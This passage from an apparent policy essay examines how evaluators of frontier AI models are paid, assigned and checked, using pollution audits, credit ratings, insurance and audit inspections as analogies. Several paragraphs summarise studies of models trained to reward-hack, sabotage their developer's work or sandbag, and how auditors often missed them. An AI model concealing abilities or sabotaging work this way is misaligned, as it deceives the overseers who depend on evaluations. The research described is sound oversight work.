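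If a public body chose between Alder and Birch, neither evaluator would gain much by pleasing Heron's developer, even if the developer still paid the $2 million bill. The terms of payment would still matter, because an evaluator paid $500,000 for $2 million of work will probably skip some of it, and one that can accept a bonus from the developer afterwards is hardly independent.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

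Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits. The factories in this study hired private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution in three seasons. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

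*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state regulator. The test covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that it had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later and at the same place in the plant. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter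 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants in the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
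| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems. The same firm was less likely to report that a plant met the limits when it worked in the new system, so having better auditors doesn't explain the improvement.

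Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the difference came from cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70% of its actions when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

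The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

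The regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Auditors now receive a predetermined fee, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, a funder of the study.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't answer this, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat readings. Without repeat readings, auditors who were paid a higher fee could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent the results. Random assignment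 would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

Separate evidence suggests that paying auditors a bonus for accuracy made them more accurate. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after falling through the first year. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same moment.

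Repeating the measurements is the hardest part to copy for frontier AI, although some tests are easy to repeat. If Alder reports that Heron refused 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests, a second evaluator can test the same version on another 1,000 similar requests within days. If both evaluators were honest, their results would usually differ by less than two percentage points, so a large gap would be a good reason to investigate Alder.

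A trial with novices is harder to check by repeating it. The Heron trial, with 100 people in each group, had a standard error of about 4.7 points, so two honest trials of that size could differ by 13 points by chance. Repeating the trial would cost a great deal and still not show whether Alder had invented its figure. A bonus for matching the second result would mostly reward luck, or encourage Alder to guess what the other evaluator would find.

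Duflo and colleagues mention an alternative from economic theory, in which whoever pays the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat because pollution varied on its own. The AI equivalent is giving evaluators a model with a planted fault. This tests whether evaluators work carefully, but not whether they can find dangers that nobody knew how to plant.

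Auditors in Gujarat also needed little from the factory beyond entry to the site, whereas an evaluator of Heron needs internal records, computing power and staff who will answer questions. The developer could punish an assigned evaluator by being slow to provide these. With only a few evaluators in the lottery, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again. Assignment and central payment would therefore need to be backed by a legal right of access.

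Changing auditors every year would also waste effort where evaluators need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might last longer than a year in complex settings such as financial auditing. With a three-year assignment to Heron's developer, a new evaluator wouldn't have to learn the same systems each year, but the evaluator and developer would have more time to become friendly.

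### When investors pay for the rating

Another way to change an evaluator's incentives is to have the people who rely on its results pay for them. The Egan-Jones Rating Company sells its credit ratings to investors, while S&P charges the companies it rates. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it.

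S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, entered the market. Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes, according to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), a summary of the study. Becker and Milbourn found the opposite when S&P faced more competition from Fitch, which, like S&P, charges the companies it rates. A plausible explanation is that Fitch competed with S&P for the same clients, while Egan-Jones gave investors a rating to compare with S&P's.

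The comparison isn't an experiment. Egan-Jones probably started with companies that interested its subscribers, and S&P may have watched those companies more closely anyway.

Payment by investors doesn't guarantee a better rating either. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors can also want high ratings, because rules often let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. They therefore benefit most from bonds that combine a high rating with the high yield of a riskier bond. In an unpublished draft, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as would be expected if it were serving such investors.

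A hospital that buys Heron could have the same mixed motives. It wants to know whether Heron gives sound medical advice. But if the law let hospitals use only certified models, the hospital might also want an evaluator that would certify the model it had already bought.

The most promising lesson from Xia's study is that an outsider can improve an evaluator's work without replacing the evaluator. A university with a public grant could test Heron and publish its results alongside Alder's. Egan-Jones could use public accounts to rate a company without its consent, but the university could test only the public version of Heron unless the law gave it access to the version without safeguards.

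### The Senate votes to assign credit raters

After mortgage ratings failed in 2008, the United States came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The amendment would have applied to structured securities, such as those based on pools of mortgages.

Under the amendment, an issuer would have asked a new board, supervised by the SEC, for its first rating. Investor representatives would have held most of the board's seats. The board would have picked the rating agency, by lottery or rotation if it wished, and reviewed the agencies' performance. Issuers would still have paid a reasonable fee, so the amendment separated choosing the agency from paying it. Issuers could also have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice, but could no longer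 have avoided the assigned one.

The House bill had no such provision. When negotiators merged the two bills, they replaced the board with a study by the SEC. The final law required the SEC to create an assignment system after the study, using the Senate's design unless it found a better one, but only as far as the SEC judged this necessary or appropriate. The SEC could therefore decide not to create one. Its staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC issued other rules for rating agencies in 2014 but never created an assignment system.

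Opponents had serious concerns that agencies with guaranteed work might stop investing in better methods, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as one the government had endorsed. The board would also have had to judge which agencies were accurate. That would have taken longer than checking auditors in Gujarat, because a bond can take years to default, while the regulator there could compare an auditor's reading with a second one after ten days.

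The timing problem would be worse for Heron, since evaluators might never learn whether they were right about a catastrophe. But this is a weaker argument against assignment than it seems, because if nobody can tell which evaluator is most accurate, the developer can't choose on accuracy either, though it can still tell which one is lenient.

### Ways to pay for the evaluation of AI

Several systems could separate the developer's money from its choice of evaluator. They differ in how much competition they leave.

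| System | Who bears the cost | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the fee | What evaluators compete on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | The two negotiate | Price, speed, expertise and leniency |
| Pooled fund | Developers, through a levy | A fund administrator | Evaluators bid | Quality first, then price |
| Lottery | The developer or a fund | Chance | The state | Very little, unless good work earns more assignments |
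| Review on a regulator's order | The examined company | The regulator or the company | Whoever appoints the reviewer negotiates it | The confidence of whoever appoints them |
| User fees | Developers | Nobody, as one agency does the work | Law | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer and evaluator negotiate | How well they predict losses, and price |

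Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on the AI companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund in advance, much as US public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Each company's fee would reflect the number and complexity of its models, how much they change, and the access evaluators need.

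One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money into a fund, assign the evaluations and pay for them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't favour evaluators whose findings were convenient.

The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

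- The first pays for ordinary evaluations.
- The second is a reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting models and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
- The third funds shared test methods, training and new evaluators.
- The fourth pays for public reports on the combined findings.
- The fifth covers administration, appeals and financial audits.

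Evaluators would compete by submitting a plan for each job. The administrator would first check their expertise, staff and security, then compare prices only among those that were good enough. It would also consider the results of earlier quality reviews of their work. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for finding more faults.

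If five developers each released a model every two months, 30 evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $60 million, or $12 million per developer if they split it equally. Repeating one in five would add $2.4 million per developer. These costs are modest for companies of this size, and the second account would pay for repeat checks like those Gujarat used.

The fund keeps the useful part of competition if the administrator can recognise a good plan. But the administrator's mistakes would affect every evaluation, because it would be the only buyer. Kalkar and colleagues would also require evaluators to follow the approved plan to be paid, and to document and justify any changes. If that rule were too strict, an evaluator who noticed something odd about Heron might hesitate to pursue it.

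Companies could also create a fund voluntarily. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support six years of work by its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. This protects them while the money lasts, but the board relies on Meta to add more. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, so neither is its only funder. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results.

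The state could assign evaluators by a simple lottery, which would require less judgment than a pooled fund. According to CalMatters, a panel appointed by California's governor has recommended that the state consider assigning evaluators. A lottery with equal odds would end competition over better tests, as Scholl objects, but the odds could depend on how many planted faults each evaluator finds. If Alder found nine of ten and Birch found three, Alder could get three times as many assignments. The firms would then compete on their ability to find faults, although both might concentrate on the kinds the state tends to plant.

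The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial company to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the authority or the company appoints the expert, and the company always pays. Experts compete for the regulator's confidence when the authority appoints them, but some of the conflict of interest returns if the company chooses its own reviewer.

This system suits investigations. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a regulator with this power could have appointed METR, decided how many days METR needed on site, and sent OpenAI the bill. The system is less suitable for routine tests before release, because a regulator usually needs a reason to order a review. Kalkar and colleagues note that lawmakers would have to define which reasons are sufficient for AI.

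Since 1992, US drug companies have paid user fees that fund the FDA's review of their clinical trials. They can't choose a different reviewer, so evaluators don't compete at this stage. The same $2 million fee on 30 models a year would give the US testing centre $60 million, six times its present budget.

Drug companies nevertheless gained some influence, because the fees came with targets for how quickly the FDA must decide. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA discusses the targets with the industry before each renewal. Developers that paid for a testing agency would similarly press it to work quickly. A permanent fee would give them less leverage than one that regularly needs their support to continue.

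### Can insurers do the choosing?

The AI Frontiers essay against having developers pay their evaluators, which the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) republished, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of privately certified safety. It argues that an evaluator that wrongly approves Heron mainly risks its reputation, while an insurer that wrongly considers it safe may have to pay the victims from its own capital. The essay calls California's SB 813 a failed bill, but the state enacted it in September 2026. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that bill.

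Suppose an insurer, Cedar, sells Heron's developer a policy that pays up to $500 million. If Heron has a 1% chance each year of causing damage that uses up the policy, Cedar should expect to pay an average of $5 million a year, compared with $500,000 if the chance is 0.1%. If a lenient evaluator persuades Cedar to charge only $1 million a year when the risk is 1%, Cedar loses an average of $4 million a year. Cedar would therefore rather hire a careful evaluator, and could offer the developer a lower premium for better safeguards.

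Insurance therefore needn't replace evaluators. Alder and Birch could still compete, but for a client that loses money when they are wrong. This works only if the developer is legally liable for the harm. Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse would remove much of Cedar's reason to care about misuse.

An insurer with many clients can also gain from safety work that no single client would fund. A LawAI blog post, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner gets only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gets most of it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how a mutual insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 improved firefighting equipment and encouraged people to build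 with brick. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly pay for research on safeguards that all of them could use.

### A $500 million policy and a $100 billion disaster

Insurance gives much weaker incentives when the possible loss is far larger than the policy. If Heron contributed to a biological attack that did $100 billion of damage, Cedar would pay only $500 million. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 1% to 0.1% would be worth $900 million a year to society but only $4.5 million a year to Cedar. Cedar would refuse to pay $10 million a year for it, even though society would gain 90 times the cost.

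Catastrophe bonds could put more money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them regular interest, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. With $10 billion of bonds, the same reduction in risk would be worth $90 million a year to investors, much more than $4.5 million but only a tenth of its value to society. Investors with small shares might also leave the careful checking to others.

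The state could cover the rest. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms). They would pay a fee for each training run based on the effective compute it used. But a fee based only on compute would give Heron's developer a reason to train a smaller model and no reason to improve its safeguards. To reward safeguards, the agency running the programme would have to judge how dangerous each model is, and no private investor would lose money if it judged badly.

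Insurers also have little data for setting premiums, whereas fire insurers can draw on records of thousands of fires. If five developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, the record would still be statistically consistent with an 11% yearly risk for each. Trout and colleagues, who favour AI insurance, acknowledge that good models of frontier AI risk don't yet exist. At first, insurers would depend on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

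Insurers also don't necessarily know what they are insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which AI models their clients use or whether clients have the safety controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers never developed a good way to verify clients' security. They could price the risk but did little to reduce it.

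Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier models, and insurers rather than a legislature would have made that decision.

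Competition between insurers creates a further problem, because the developer would shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient evaluator. Say Cedar correctly puts the yearly risk at 1% and charges $6 million, while a rival, Dogwood, asks few questions and charges $1 million. The developer will choose Dogwood, which has a 95% chance of going five years without a claim. If a claim does come, Dogwood may go bankrupt, but its owners can lose only what they invested.

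Regulators could require Dogwood to hold $500 million in reserve for this policy, so that its owners would have more to lose. They could also require all insurers to share the risk through one pool. This would prevent undercutting, and the pool would gain from safety improvements at every developer. But like the fund administrator, the pool would be the only buyer of evaluations, and a developer it refused to cover would have no other insurer.

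Insurance is more promising for smaller and more frequent harms. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel company, sued Google for $110 million over false search results that it said had cost it sales. A few dozen such claims would show insurers how losses vary with the model and its safeguards, and an insurer that misjudged the risk would find out within a few years. For a biological attack, a party other than the developer could still choose the evaluator, but it would need a reason to care about losses well beyond its own capital.

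## Who checks the evaluators?

Whether a developer, a fund or an insurer chooses the evaluator, somebody has to check the quality of its work. Counting disasters won't work for the worst harms, because even a careless evaluator could go years without one.

### How long would a clean record take?

Suppose every model Alder certifies has the same yearly chance, *p*, of contributing to a catastrophe, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* model-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made that record less than 5% likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

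| Model-years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk per model that fits the record | Time needed with ten certified models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 years |
| 100 | 3% | 10 years |
| 300 | 1% | 30 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 years |

An evaluator with ten certified models at any time would need 30 years without a catastrophe to show that each model's yearly risk of causing one is below 1 in 100. Even that would not be reassuring, because ten models with a 1% yearly risk each would produce a catastrophe about once a decade. The evaluator would also have replaced its staff and methods several times in those 30 years, so its early record would be weak evidence about its current work.

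A catastrophe would be better evidence, but not conclusive. Suppose each model certified by a careful evaluator has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, each model certified by a careless one has a 1% chance, and each evaluator has ten certified models for ten years. The careless evaluator has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the careful one has a 9.5% chance. If the two kinds of evaluator are equally common, about 13% of those whose models cause a catastrophe are careful. An overseer who wants to act before anyone is hurt has to examine the evaluators' work.

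### Reading the auditors' files

Financial auditors pose a similar problem, since most companies with badly audited accounts don't collapse. Until 2002, large US audit firms mainly reviewed each other. Deloitte's clean review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, came out weeks after Enron went bankrupt. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do the inspections instead. It must inspect firms with 100 or more public clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

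Inspectors read the firm's working papers, question its staff and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without repeating the audit. They choose the audits partly by risk and partly at random. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, says it picks about 55 out of thousands (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). That figure is probably for a single large firm, because the board expected to inspect 930 audits in total in 2024.

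Audit firms try to guess which files the inspectors will want. Logothetis, a retired partner of Ernst & Young, said that firms send "an army of people" to review their working papers on riskier clients beforehand. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection and revised some of the files. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI evaluators should therefore choose files only after the evaluators have locked them.

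Inspections seem to make auditors more careful. Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare two groups of auditors of US-listed foreign companies: those the board could inspect and those it couldn't. In his 2016 study, the auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. These are indirect measures of quality, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't.

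Oversight also drove out some of the worst auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after the 2002 reform, and that they were of lower quality than those that stayed. Although public companies could do without these firms, AI developers would have difficulty if even five evaluators left the market.

The inspectors' own results are harder to interpret. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious gaps in the evidence fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* uses the recent decline to argue for a smaller budget. But the rate would fall whether auditors improved or inspectors looked less hard. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gives reasons to suspect, but does not establish, that the board is under pressure to go easy on the largest firms.

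The board's independence looks weaker than it did two years ago. It survived a serious attempt to abolish it, but lost about 5% of its staff (Canadian Accountant). The SEC, which appoints its members, replaced four of the five in January 2026 (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back*, 2026). The SEC also approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, which cuts the chair's pay by 52% (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). In June the board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026).

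Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control. He told a conference in June that the board now draws conclusions about whole firms from a "non-statistical sample of audits" (CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). Inspectors would still read some files to check how the system works in practice. Concentrating on the system may be sensible for a firm with thousands of audits, but it would be a mistake for an AI evaluator that does ten evaluations a year, because an inspector could read most of them.

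Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors. This non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect auditors. It could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. They want much of its board to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members so that no single government can capture the body. They also hope it could pay more than government does, but the PCAOB's recent pay cuts show how easily a government can take that advantage away.

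The small number of frontier models would make inspection easier. Suppose evaluators complete 30 evaluations a year and the inspectorate inspects ten at random. An evaluator that cuts corners on three of the 30 has a 72% chance of having at least one of them inspected. If each inspection takes three people two weeks, ten would take 60 person-weeks, a little more than a year's work for one person.

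Inspectors would need the raw results as well as the final report, because some errors cannot be seen in an evaluation's published numbers. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) collects such errors. In one, a program that picks out a model's answers from longer text may miss them if a change in the question leads the model to phrase them differently. This lowers the score, so the model appears to have got worse to anyone who reads only the report.

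### Planting flaws for evaluators to find

An inspector can see whether an evaluator followed its plan, but not whether the plan would have found a flaw. To test that, somebody has to give the evaluator a model with a known flaw.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only send the model questions and read the answers, which is all that many outside evaluators can do today. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

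Later tests have produced very different results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a light version of its own pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but these conversations were lost in a summary of about 2,100.

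Auditors did much worse when the models' makers were trying to fool them. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations trained five models, two of which concealed part of their ability. After 160 hours, the auditing team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two concealing models and wrongly flagged the three that concealed nothing. After another 80 hours, and with permission to train the models further, it had two of the five right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

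The three clean models matter as much as the two flawed ones, because an evaluator that calls every model dangerous will find every planted flaw. Overseers must therefore also hand out clean models and count false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare. An AI auditor found the planted flaw in 96% of its runs. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small irregularities, and 15% of the 1,089 weren't in the model at all. A developer that received such a list would need a lot of time to find the items that mattered.

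Planting flaws produces evidence much faster than waiting for disasters. The rule of three applies here too, so an evaluator that finds 30 planted flaws in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 10% of flaws of that kind. An institute could run 30 tests in a year or two. Ten tests would be too few to rank evaluators precisely, since an evaluator that finds nine out of ten flaws could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

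Comparing evaluators fairly requires giving them the same tests. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours and tested an automated auditor on them with different tools. Averaged across the tools, the auditor identified 51.3% of the behaviours in the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2% in the hardest. The same auditor could therefore look mediocre or poor depending on how the models it was given were trained.

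This also limits what the tests can show about natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow, deliberate training can leave clear traces in a model. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberate training could instead make a flaw harder to find, because a model that has learned a concealed habit directly doesn't need to reason about it where auditors might see. Nobody knows which effect is larger for the flaws that arise by accident in a model like Heron.

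Suppose an evaluator, Alder, finds 90% of planted flaws, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing wrong with a model, Heron. If half of all models have a flaw, there is still a 9% chance that Heron has one. If one in ten does, the chance is about 1%. Both figures assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If Alder finds only 30% of natural flaws, the chances rise to 41% and 7%. Planted flaws are therefore more useful for ruling out bad evaluators than for showing that a model is safe. An evaluator that misses an easy planted flaw will probably miss similar natural ones.

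The test also has to be blind. If Birch knows which job is the test, it can assign its best people to that job. An altered copy of Heron would have to arrive like any other assignment, which requires the developer's help. But a developer that knew about the flaw could warn a friendly evaluator. A public institute could reduce this risk by choosing the flaw itself, training the copy on the developer's computers, and telling only a few of the developer's staff.

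### Doing the test twice

A second evaluator can check the first one's work on the real Heron, with whatever natural flaws it has. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

A second evaluator can check the first one's work in three ways, which differ in cost. It can reanalyse the raw data, which takes days and would reveal errors in scoring or arithmetic. It can rerun automated tests on the same version of Heron, which would also reveal invented results. Or it can design its own test, which costs about as much as the first evaluation but is the only option that can expose a bad method.

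Developers have tried something like the third option on each other. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Competitors have the skills and computing power for this, but they also have a commercial interest in the outcome and would not want to give a rival their unreleased models.

Overseers should be careful about faulting an evaluator because a second one finds something new. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that taking the best of two human audits raised the average score for identifying planted flaws from 21.9% to 33.9%. When honest auditors each find so little, two of them will often report different things. A missed flaw should count against Alder only if most competent evaluators would have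 found it, or if Alder's files show that it skipped the work.

### Suing an evaluator or taking its licence

Inspections and repeat tests will change an evaluator's behaviour only if it stands to lose something from bad results. One possibility is to let victims sue. But an evaluator, like a developer or an insurer, can't pay out more than it has, so lawsuits would mainly deter carelessness about smaller harms.

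Too much liability can also drive away careful evaluators. Suppose Alder makes $400,000 in profit on a $2 million evaluation, and the firm is worth $100 million. If the job has a 0.5% chance of leading to a lawsuit that bankrupts Alder even though it did everything properly, the expected loss is $500,000, so Alder should turn the job down. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to avoid the most dangerous systems for this reason, although those systems most need testing.

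Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer might sue an auditor whose honest findings damaged its sales or share price. The threat of a lawsuit would push evaluators towards leniency, since the developer is much richer and knows whom to blame. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, narrow enough that victims can still recover damages from either the auditor or the developer. A sensible version would make it very hard for a developer to sue over a critical report written in good faith, but leave evaluators liable to victims for fabricated or reckless work.

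An evaluator has more to fear from losing its licence than from a lawsuit, but only if the authority would really revoke it. Arthur Andersen was one of the five firms that audited nearly all large US companies. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. Enron alone had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron failed, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. Most of its roughly 28,000 US employees had never worked on Enron's accounts. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

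Four large audit firms remained, and a big company often had fewer to choose from because an auditor can't also be its client's consultant. In 2005, KPMG admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors made it pay $456 million but agreed to drop the criminal charge if it reformed. A conviction might have left only three large firms. By contrast, in May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small firm with hundreds of public clients, for what it called massive fraud. Those clients had to find new auditors quickly, but they had many other small firms to choose from.

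Authorities can impose penalties harsher than a fine but short of closure. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking new public audit clients for six months because it had a business relationship with a company it audited. The firm lost potential income, but its existing clients kept their auditor. An AI regulator could similarly bar Alder from taking new clients. It could also ban the individuals responsible, make Alder pay for a repeat evaluation, or suspend its licence for biological tests while letting it continue cybersecurity tests.

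Penalties are weaker when they take years to arrive. By law, the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said that audit firms try to "slow roll" these cases so that the public doesn't learn of them for years (National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026)). If a case against Birch took three years and Birch tested ten models a year, developers would base decisions about 30 more models on its work before customers learned that the work was in doubt. A regulator could publish the charge early, along with Birch's reply.

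### Europe's device certifiers before and after PIP

The European Union has already tried to reform a market of competing private certifiers. Since the 1990s, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices has needed a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company approved by a national government. By 2012 there were about 80 notified bodies. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, and a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU, so a government with a weak process for approving these bodies could expose patients in every other member state to unsafe devices.

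The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large and respected German certification body. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and announced each one beforehand. Its main task was to review PIP's quality system, and it never tested the implants or looked at PIP's purchasing records, which would have shown what the company was buying. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

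Liability is a poor deterrent when the law hasn't specified what a careful certifier must do. When a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs that a device broke the rules. For more than a decade, French courts issued conflicting decisions on whether the company was liable.

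In 2012, journalists at the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* ran a known-answer test of several notified bodies. They invented a company with a metal hip implant, based the design on a recalled implant, and offered it to the notified bodies for approval. At least one was ready to approve it.

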